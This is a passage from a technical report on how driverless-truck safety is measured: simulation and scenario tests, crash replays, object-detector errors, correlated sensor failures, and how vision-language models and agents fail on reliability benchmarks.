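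Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate the researchers used, 3.00 per million miles. The test also revealed specific faults. At one roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after planning a path around another car, a bug its developers fixed after the researchers reported it. It often failed to slow for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several crashes. It also stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, because its predictions didn't account for traffic lights.

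To check the simulator, the researchers compared crashes among its human drivers with Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulated drivers' error rates to match real crash statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A stronger check would use crash data from a city left out of the tuning. The researchers also had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulated traffic. These weaknesses could hardly explain a thousandfold difference, but they would matter a great deal for a system that performed about as well as a human driver.

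### The track tests and the study's limits

The researchers also ran small tests at the real Mcity. They put a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5 through five cases in which a dummy car turned left across its path and five in which a dummy child stepped into the road. Robotic platforms moved the dummies. The Tesla passed all ten. If the cases were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers describe these tests as a demonstration that the method works on a track and don't give the car an overall result.

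Researchers tested Autoware in a real Lincoln MKZ on an otherwise empty track, with simulated traffic around it. It had several kinds of crash, as it did in simulation, but the study gives no crash rate for the track tests. In one case, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

In both the simulation and the Lincoln tests, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the true positions of everything around it. The thousandfold difference therefore comes entirely from how the system predicted, planned and drove, and errors in interpreting camera and lidar data would add to it. Liu and colleagues list bypassing perception as a limitation, along with the difficulty of simulating realistic human behaviour for long periods. Their 14 skills do not cover all urban driving, and only one concerns obeying traffic law. The test also covers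 daytime city driving with a 30 mph limit, which is far from the conditions of highway freight.

### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Zhao, Strigini and three colleagues object that scenario tests usually leave the remaining risk unknown, however many cases the vehicle passes. A pass rate describes the cases that the testers chose. To find the risk on the road, one also needs to know how often each type of scenario occurs there, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out:

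failure probability per scenario = sum, over all types, of (failure rate in that type × its share of real driving)

A higher pass rate on a scenario test doesn't show how much less often a truck will fail on the road, or how much harm will be prevented. Suppose half of a test's cases are cut-ins and half are wrong-way drivers, and a truck fails 1% of the cut-ins and 50% of the wrong-way cases. It passes 74.5% of the test. If its developer fixes every wrong-way failure, the pass rate rises to 99.5%. But if cut-ins make up 1 in 100 real scenarios and wrong-way drivers 1 in a million, failures from the two combined fall by only about 0.5%, from 100.5 to 100 per million scenarios. The fix could still be worthwhile, because a head-on collision is more likely to kill someone than a collision during a cut-in.

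Fixing many faults can do little to reduce failures if each fault rarely causes one. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ordinary driving finds faults roughly in proportion to how often they cause failures, but testers can devote most of a scenario test to faults that rarely do.

Whether scenario tests or ordinary driving would find a fault sooner depends on how common the affected type of scenario is. Suppose testers divide their effort equally among 100 types of scenario, and a fault affects only one. If that type makes up 0.01% of real driving, it gets 100 times as many tests as it would in ordinary driving, but if it makes up 20%, it gets a twentieth as many.

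Even Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario tests can measure risk if testers weight the results by how often each scenario occurs in real driving. The Driving Intelligence Test weights its results this way, but the Behavioral Competency Test does not. The weights are hard to estimate for rare scenarios, and they change when roadworks begin or traffic patterns shift.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, relies on testing a wide range of scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing* describes its scenario database, which draws on human crashes, the company's own driving and expert knowledge. After more than ten years of road testing, Waymo maintains that the database converges on a representative set for the places where it operates. This answers the concern that testers have overlooked common dangers. But the claim applies only to situations in which the Waymo vehicle responds to someone else's mistake,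 and calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

Scenario tests are much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. A system that hits a pedestrian in 79% of competency-test runs where the collision was designed to be avoidable is unfit to drive in a city, even if the exact frequency of such encounters is unknown.

### Replaying fatal crashes

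Aurora's perfect score on 29 simulated fatal crashes from Interstate 45 is the best-known scenario evidence for driverless trucks. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) limits the result to crashes started by a driver the system could have replaced. *Driverless, not ruleless* (Interiano, 2026) repeats the result to argue for federal rules but omits this condition, so a reader could take the 29 to be all the fatal truck crashes on the route.

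The condition makes a perfect score much easier to achieve. In 2021, Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its system replaced either the driver who started the conflict or the driver who had to respond. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that the system avoided all 52 crashes in the first role, mostly by obeying red lights, staying in its lane and yielding. In the second role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. The other three were unchanged because another vehicle hit Waymo's from behind.

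Waymo also gave more reason to trust its reconstructions than Aurora did. An outside engineering firm produced them without knowing the client or the study's purpose. Waymo ran each simulation five times and counted the worst outcome. Aurora has not published its reconstructions, its assumptions or the number of crashes it left out. Aurora varied the vehicles' speeds and positions and reports "consistently strong performance", but gives no figures. Even if the 29 crashes were a random sample and the simulations were perfect, 29 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 10% in crashes of this kind.

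Aurora did try both roles in a later study of 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California. *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024) concludes that Aurora's system "would not have caused" any of them, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them all. According to a disclaimer, details may differ between the real and simulated crashes.

Replays also overstate the machine's advantage, because every human driver in the sample has already crashed. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing Waymo's system against a model of human driving behaviour in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the human model reduced it by 84%. The system did better in these simulations, but by much less than a comparison with the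 original drivers would suggest. This method still covers only responses to other people's mistakes.

### Crashes that human drivers don't cause

Replays leave out any new crashes that a driverless truck might cause. In April 2022, a truck operated by the developer TuSimple suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 in Arizona, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. It was following an old computer command, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. According to an internal account cited by Heavy Duty Trucking, the command was two and a half minutes old and was carried out because a person in the cab had engaged the system without rebooting it properly. The safety driver steered back, and nobody was hurt.

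At 65 mph, a truck covers 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes. No human driver makes a turn that late, so a library of human drivers' crashes would not include a crash caused by such a delay.

New crashes caused by driverless trucks can cancel out the benefit of the crashes they avoid. Human-driven large trucks are involved in 1.58 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Driverless trucks that avoided 90% of these would still have a higher fatal crash rate if they caused more than one new fatal crash every 70 million miles. Aurora's fleet could cause that many even if all 29 of its simulations were accurate.

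Simulated traffic is better than fixed scenarios at finding new crashes, because the system drives continuously and its own driving can lead to dangerous situations. Autoware's roundabout fault appeared only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a fixed scenario could easily have missed. But a simulator can only reveal faults in the parts it includes. If engineers leave out the start-up procedure, for instance, more simulated miles won't show what happens when somebody skips a step.

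### Checking the simulator against the road

Every simulated result depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, and UN rules on simulation require evidence that the simulator is credible. Zhao and colleagues propose a test that compares failure rates in simulated and real scenarios. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. After engineers improve the simulator, the vehicle has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.9%), and the simulator passes.

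The assessor then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimates that the near-miss rate in the simulator is between 2.69% and 2.98%. The 500 real scenarios are compatible with a rate between about 1.8% and 5%, and running more simulations cannot narrow that range.

The comparison is almost useless for crashes. If a truck crashes in one of every million scenarios, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly include no crashes. A small simulated sample would probably include none either, whether or not the simulator modeled the cause of the crashes. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a mismatch as a good reason to distrust the simulator or the real sample, but do not treat a match as proof that the simulator is accurate. To establish accuracy, an assessor also needs evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and how its developers built it. Zhao and colleagues leave the method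 for combining these kinds of evidence to future work.

A simulator that produces impossible crashes wastes engineers' time, but one that leaves out a real hazard can get someone killed. Sensor simulation is a likely source of such omissions. The Michigan study bypassed perception, and Waymo's 2021 study reproduced only the average performance of its sensors. Aurora has a tool that recreates what its sensors would detect at long range, but has not published how closely the results match real recordings.

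## How vision models fail and when their errors cause crashes

The Michigan researchers gave Autoware the true position of everything around it. On a real road, a driving system has to work out those positions from camera images, laser returns and radar echoes. It does this mainly with neural networks called detectors. Several times a second, a detector lists the objects around the vehicle, each with a type, a position, a size and a confidence score. Another program, the tracker, links successive lists to estimate how each object is moving. The planning software relies on the tracked list, so it cannot brake for an object missing from that list.

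### The errors a detector makes

A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give an object the wrong type, or get its position, size or speed wrong. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues use these four categories in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) and point out that an error in any of them may or may not matter. If a vehicle mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but still brakes, the error is probably harmless.

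Misses tend to be the most dangerous errors. *TRIM* (2026) calls them silent because the planning software gets no sign that anything is wrong. The paper describes a monitor that checks the detector's internal activity over several frames for signs of a miss.

False detections can make a vehicle brake hard for no reason. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates that at 81 mph, a one-second false alarm causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 66 feet away. These figures are for cars. False alarms are a greater concern for trucks, since cars running into the back of trucks already account for about a fifth of fatal two-vehicle truck crashes.

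Small position errors can also combine to cause a wrong driving decision. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, so the system miscalculates its speed and the self-driving vehicle turns left when it should wait.

The confidence score also causes problems. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the detections with a score of 90% are real. Developers choose a cutoff and discard detections that score below it. Raising the cutoff removes more false detections but also more real ones. If fog makes the scores too low, a cutoff that worked in clear weather will start to remove real vehicles. Objects that the detector never reports have no score, so lowering the cutoff can't recover them.

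### What average precision measures

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision, where a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. In the KITTI driving benchmark, for example, the overlap must be at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover if the object is a car, and 50% if it is a pedestrian.

Suppose a test contains four vehicles and a detector reports four boxes. In order of confidence, they are correct, correct, false and correct. At each correct box, the share of boxes so far that are correct is 100%, 100% and 75%. The vehicle it never found counts as zero, so in a simple version of the measure:

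average precision = (100% + 100% + 75% + 0%) ÷ 4 = 69%

Mean average precision, or mAP, averages this result over the types of object.

The score would be 69% whether the vehicle the detector missed was parked behind a fence or stopped in the truck's lane. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticizes overall scores for revealing little about where a detector fails. The score also doesn't reflect how long each miss lasts. Oboril and colleagues note that the error rate is the same for one 500-frame miss as for 100 five-frame misses.

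Test results can also omit delays. According to *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), testers may compare a detector's output with the scene at the moment the sensors recorded it. This compares positions fairly but leaves out computing time. A detector that takes 0.3 seconds could get a perfect score, even though a truck at 65 mph would have moved 29 feet before the result was ready.

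### Rain, darkness, sensor faults and rare objects

A detector's score applies to the conditions in its test set. The detector can perform much worse under distribution shift, when the conditions it meets in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. Researchers often study this by altering nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, to imitate bad weather and faulty sensors.

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested a detector that combines cameras with lidar. Its mAP was 68.5% on the original recordings and 65.7% with the cameras obscured. When the researchers deleted 90% of the lidar points to imitate dense fog or heavy rain, mAP fell to 50.1%, because the camera images, though clear, could not make up for the missing lidar data. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also found that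 damaged lidar data reduced accuracy much more than damaged images did, in every model it tested.

Some detectors lose less accuracy than others when their input is corrupted. The detector in *DepthFusion* (2025) averaged 63.1% across many kinds of corruption, 6.7 points below its score on clean data, and lost less than 3 points in simulated bad weather. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors on 16 kinds of corruption and found that accuracy on clean data was not strongly related to robustness, so a buyer could not identify a robust detector from its ordinary test score.

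Darkness mainly affects cameras, because lidar supplies its own light. *Inverse++* (2025) compared several camera-based models and found that all of them performed worse in rain and significantly worse at night. Fog, rain, snow and low sun are a bigger problem for a vehicle with both sensors, and *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates all four as disturbing cameras and lidar at once. Its simulated fog also removes more lidar points at long range, where a fast truck most needs them. The BEVFusion test deletes points at random, so it does not reproduce this greater loss at long range.

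Detectors are harder to test on rare objects. Researchers can add fog to thousands of pictures of ordinary cars, but they may have only a few pictures of overturned trailers. If a detector finds all 30 trailers in a test set, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 different trailers without a miss. Extra frames of the same trailer would add little evidence. If the test set counts trailers as a common type of object, such as trucks, the detector could miss every overturned one and its mAP would hardly change.

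### Missed frames come in runs

If a detector misses an object in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the object in five given consecutive frames is 1 in 10 billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that a miss in one frame means a miss in all five, the chance is 1 in 100.

The actual figure is much closer to one in a hundred, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, and whatever hid an object in one frame will probably hide it in the next. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a car that a lidar detector lost for three frames, probably because it was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light, causes that would not go away in a tenth of a second.

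Oboril and colleagues ran a lidar detector on 25,200 frames of recorded driving and found three misses serious enough to cause a severe crash. Together these lasted 17 frames, with at least 14 pairs of missed frames next to each other. If the 17 frames had been scattered at random, there would have been only about a 1% chance of even one such pair.

Some of this clustering arises because a miss counts as severe only while an object is dangerously close. Three misses are also too few for a precise estimate. But if the detector with a 1% miss rate had runs of this average length, it would miss all five frames in a given five-frame sequence about 1 time in 220. That is about half as often as if misses were fully correlated, and 46 million times as often as if they were independent.

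A tracker that assumes missed detections are independent can also discard a real car. In Motro and Ghosh's example, the tracker starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists, and the detector misses the car in 5% of frames. Three misses in a row reduce that probability to 11% if the tracker treats them as independent, but only to 87.5% if it allows for misses to persist. In the second case, the tracker is much more likely to recognise the car when the detector picks it up again.

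### How far ahead a loaded truck must see

A missed frame matters more when the truck has little distance to spare. Braking figures for cars can provide an estimate of the minimum detection range.

1. At 65 mph, a truck covers 95 feet per second.
2. A car braking at 7.06 m/s², the dry-road limit in the Michigan study, needs 196 feet to stop from that speed.
3. A loaded tractor-trailer needs up to 40% more, according to IIHS, or 275 feet.
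4. Oboril and colleagues allow half a second before the brakes act, which adds 48 feet.

The truck must therefore recognise an obstacle at least 323 feet away. This assumes a dry road, good brakes, an emergency stop and a detector that finds the object immediately. The three severe misses in Oboril and colleagues' data lasted 1.1 seconds on average. A miss of that length would add 108 feet, bringing the required distance to 431 feet. If a wet road also halved the braking force, the truck would need about 705 feet.

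Without that extra 108 feet, the truck would still be going about 41 mph when it reached the obstacle. A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance, so even a short delay in braking can turn a near miss into a fatal crash.

Aurora says its long-range lidar can track objects more than 1,470 feet away, over twice the wet-road figure. That margin is comfortable for a large vehicle, but a sensor's maximum range doesn't measure how often a detector recognises a small, dark or unfamiliar object at that distance. For example, in an image from a camera with 30 pixels per degree, a person lying on the road and rising one foot above it would be only four pixels high at 431 feet.

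Long range also reduces the benefit of having both cameras and lidar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance affects camera detectors more than lidar detectors. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that camera and lidar detections are most redundant for objects very close to the vehicle. A truck may depend mostly on one of the two sensors at the distances it needs for an emergency stop.

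### Which errors lead to collisions

Most misses do not cause a crash, because nothing dangerous is happening at the time. Oboril and colleagues estimate the crash rate by multiplying two numbers:

crash rate = rate of severe misses × share of driving time in which a miss would cause a crash

The second number is an estimate from drone recordings of German motorways. About 20% of the time, a vehicle ahead was braking or was close and slow enough to be a danger. Human drivers on these motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To match them, a detector could have at most one severe miss in about 26,000 hours.

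The detector they tested had about two an hour, more than 50,000 times the acceptable rate. It was an academic model using a single lidar, and the researchers assumed every missed vehicle was standing still, so a commercial system should do far better. The method is more useful than the result because it converts a detector's error rate into a crash rate. However, it assumes misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy rain can hide vehicles and make them brake suddenly, so the real crash rate could be higher than the formula gives.

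How long a miss lasts also matters. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from the system's list of objects. When it was gone for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The software treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At ten frames a second, five missed frames in a row would be long enough to cause this.

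Piazzoni and colleagues found something similar when they made a simulated vehicle follow another one at 16 to 34 mph. Collisions fell as the system detected the vehicle ahead in more frames, but only up to about 75% of them. The longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect. When a pedestrian crossed the road, frequent short gaps were dangerous too. Each time the system lost track of the pedestrian, it had to start estimating their speed again, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian's path would cross the vehicle's. The researchers designed the pedestrian test to reproduce the failures behind a fatal crash in 2018.

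A larger study, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026), compares several types of error in 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Five other vehicles had the right of way and drove at up to 34 mph. In 9,661 of the runs, the simulator added errors to the list of objects before it reached the control software. The other runs had only ordinary sensor noise, and about 1% of them ended in a collision.

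| Added error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.9 times |
| Every vehicle appears at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that isn't there | 2.2 times |
| The information arrives late | 1.8 times |
| Every vehicle appears at the wrong distance | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

Errors of the same size could have very different effects. Rotating the car's view 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but rotating it 25 degrees to the left had no clear effect. All the other traffic came from the left. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no clear effect, while one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A tester who measured only the average size of the errors would miss these differences.

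The study also reports that added errors reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle, but some other difference between the runs must have contributed. In half of the runs set to include errors, the simulator decided at the start whether to add a lasting error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Only about 18% of those runs would have contained one. The average closest distance across all of those runs was 1.73 metres less than the 8.62 metres in the runs without added errors. For the 18% to account for this, errors would have had to reduce the distance in them by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the full 8.62 metres.

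The collision results seem more reliable, because the odds did not rise clearly when the chance of an error was only 1% or 5%. They probably understate the danger of a lasting error, since most of the runs in that group did not have one. Nascimento and colleagues also used a simplified controller and a single intersection, so the figures in the table would not apply to a truck on an interstate. The ranking is still plausible for a highway, where failing to detect a vehicle is also more dangerous than slightly misplacing it.

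### What redundant sensors add

Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses, so one can often detect what another misses. But like the paired aircraft computers, they can also fail together from a shared cause. If 1% of failures share a cause, two sensing channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours will fail together about once in a million hours, instead of once in 100 million if their failures were independent. If every joint failure killed someone, the pair would be no safer than a human driver.

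Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two equally reliable channels:

chance that both fail ≈ correlation × chance that one fails + (chance that one fails)²

A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and 1 means the channels always fail together. The table applies the formula to channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours.

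| Correlation | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.001 | 9 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 million hours |
| 0.1 | 100,000 hours |
| 0.6 | 17,000 hours |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of networks that recognised handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the two networks on different pictures lowered the correlation most, but it stayed near 0.6. For the eighth of the images on which the networks were most confident, the correlation was at least 0.99, so if one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. These were simple networks looking at the same images, so a camera and a radar should be less correlated, but a developer has to measure by how much.

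Cameras, lidar and radar can fail from the same causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies their faults by origin. Mud or insects can cover all three, salt and humidity can corrode their seals, vibration can shift their alignment, and a software crash can stop their data. A truck on a salted winter road could face several of these at once. Possenti and colleagues add that combining data from several sensors can hide a fault without identifying which sensor has it. A truck might then keep driving at full speed after losing its backup.

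How engineers combine the sensors also matters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that if cameras, radar and lidar feed one picture of the road, their views overlap but the sensing is not independent. Engineers can instead build separate channels, such as one using only cameras and another using radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the truck on its own. Letting either channel trigger the brakes reduces misses, but it also lets a false detection in either channel stop the truck.

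A common compromise is to brake when two out of three sensors detect something. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use this rule as an example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, designed to drive in motorway traffic jams at up to 37 mph. In the example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the vehicle fails to brake is 1.1 in 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, roughly 100 times as much data as testing the sensors separately.

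That saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only as a starting point. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to two of the sensors for the same reason. The vehicle's failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, but the 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation between sensor failures is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system.

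## How language models fail and what that means for safety-critical use

Language models learn from huge amounts of text to produce text one piece at a time, with each piece fitting what came before. Vision-language models also take in images, and vision-language-action models output movements, such as a path for a vehicle or the motions of a robot's arm. When an object detector misses a stopped car, the car is absent from its list of objects. A vision-language model given the same image can describe the road as clear, in a sentence that reads as well as a true one.

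### Where these models enter the work

The danger of a wrong output depends on how the output is used. A model in the control loop moves a machine without anyone approving each movement. An advisory model gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do. An offline model helps engineers build or test a system and never controls a vehicle on the road.

Nvidia's driving model, Alpamayo, is designed for the control loop. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it produces a path:

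1. A vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and a text prompt.
2. It writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking.
3. A second network starts with random numbers and refines them into a path, using the first model's stored calculations.

Those stored calculations cover the images and the prompt as well as the explanation, so the path can depend on things that the explanation leaves out. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes extra training to make the explanation match the driving. A match helps an engineer investigate a crash, but the explanation and the driving can match and both be wrong, for example if the model reports a pedestrian who isn't there and brakes hard.

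Writing the explanation also takes time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies this step as the main bottleneck. At 65 mph, each extra second before braking adds 95 feet to the 323 feet that a loaded truck needs to stop on a dry road.

Waymo uses related models both on the road and offline. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model, a large general model adapted to several jobs, behind its Driver, its Simulator and a Critic that evaluates the driving. Waymo used Google's Gemini to train one part of it, a vision-language model, to interpret rare and complicated scenes. Another part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Waymo (2026) has also introduced a World Model that generates artificial camera and lidar data for simulation. Offline models don't steer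 the car, but their errors can still affect safety. If the Critic overlooks a dangerous lane change, for example, engineers may never fix the fault that caused it.

A doctor uses AI as an adviser when asking a language model for possible diagnoses, as does an air traffic controller whose software transcribes radio calls and flags pilots who repeat an instruction wrongly. (EASA's current proposal on AI in aviation leaves generative models for later.) The person using the tool prevents errors only by checking its output. If a tool suggests the wrong dose in 2% of cases and a pharmacist catches nine in ten of those errors, 0.2% of patients get the wrong dose. If the pharmacist comes to trust the tool and stops checking, 2% do.

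### Driving answers that don't need the picture

A vision-language model can answer a question about a road scene correctly without using the image, because the question and general knowledge of traffic often make one answer likely. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a test of how often this happens. Its 20,498 questions and answers cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next and how the vehicle should respond. The researchers gave 12 models the original images, versions degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and completely black images.

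DriveBench has a more even mix of answers than the dataset it was built from. In that dataset, "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of the questions about the vehicle's own movement, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored well.

The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the movement of other road users. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

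| | With the image | With a black image |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3% | (not tested) |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL score almost equally well with the image, but the test with a black image shows that GPT-4o could score as well without seeing anything. The questions gave it some help by naming the camera and the object's position in the picture, from which a model can often guess which way a vehicle is heading. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score with a black image. Another language model graded those answers and gave credit for good explanations as well as correct answers.

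Because GPT-4o scored the same with and without the images, its score is poor evidence that it used them. It may still have done so, since it could have got different questions right each time. All 12 models are old, and GPT-4o is several generations behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so we can infer little about current models from these figures. The method is still useful because any developer can black out the images and repeat a test, and a regulator could ask for the result.

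The results on damaged images were similarly misleading. People became much less accurate, while most models hardly changed. A model that answers from the wording of the question is unaffected by fog in the picture, so its stable accuracy is not evidence of robustness to bad weather. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 points for darkness and for a failed camera, and some models answered that they could not tell what the object was doing. The models could often identify the problem but rarely mentioned it unprompted, as they would need to do in a truck.

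*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) examines the question for driving models, which have another shortcut: they can simply continue the vehicle's recent motion. Alpamayo, for example, receives that motion as input, and on an interstate the correct path is usually to stay in the same lane at the same speed. A model that did only this would closely match human drivers over thousands of ordinary miles, but it would not brake for a stopped truck. A fair test has to include many scenes where the right path depends on something visible ahead, and compare the model's path with and without it.

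### Different answers to the same question

A language model can get a task right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling problems, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

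They ran every task five times and calculated how consistently each model succeeded or failed:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate on the task − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. One always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance of completing each task on any run, so its consistency is 0.36. It has a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

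The consistent agent is much easier to use safely. Its developer can find the two tasks it fails and exclude them, just as Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. The inconsistent agent has no safe subset of tasks, but running each task three times independently and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 80% to about 90%. Repetition wouldn't help the consistent agent, because it fails the same two tasks every time.

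Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer ones were not reliably better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Models tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only slightly.

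Some of the variation is deliberate, because language models usually pick each piece of text partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could, but rounding differences and the load on a server can still change the output. A truck developer controls its own computer and can make a model give exactly the same output for the same input. This makes faults easier to reproduce but gives little protection on the road, because the truck never receives exactly the same images twice.

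Changes in wording caused more trouble than tool faults. The researchers rewrote each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, and separately made tools time out or return errors. Most models handled the tool faults well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. A driving model is less exposed to rewording because the developer writes the prompt once and can keep it fixed, but the problem returns if remote staff type instructions to a truck in their own words. Even a small edit to the prompt changes the driving software, so it needs new tests.

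### Confidence that doesn't identify the mistakes

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each model, after it finished a task, how confident it was. They checked whether these ratings were well calibrated, as a detector's scores should be, and whether they were higher for successes than for failures (discrimination).

A model can have good calibration but no discrimination. If it is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, its confidence matches its accuracy, but nobody can use that number to tell which answers are wrong. To measure discrimination, the researchers paired every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence. A model that assigned confidence at random would rank the success higher in about half the pairs.

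Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A truck that slowed down or asked for help whenever its confidence was low would depend on discrimination, so better calibration alone would not make it do so at the right moments.

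Recent models also broke explicit rules less often, and most violations were not severe. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues report violations separately from the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

The study covers office work, with one software setup for each set of tasks, and it predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Its results can't be used to predict how a driving model will behave, but they show that accuracy, repeatability and useful confidence improve at different rates. A developer who reports only accuracy therefore leaves the other two unknown.

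### Success rates beside failure limits

Headline figures for AI agents usually describe what a model can do at a success rate far below what a safety engineer would accept. For example, the evaluation group METR publishes time horizons for AI models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip) explains that researchers record how long skilled people take over various tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance reaches 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks.

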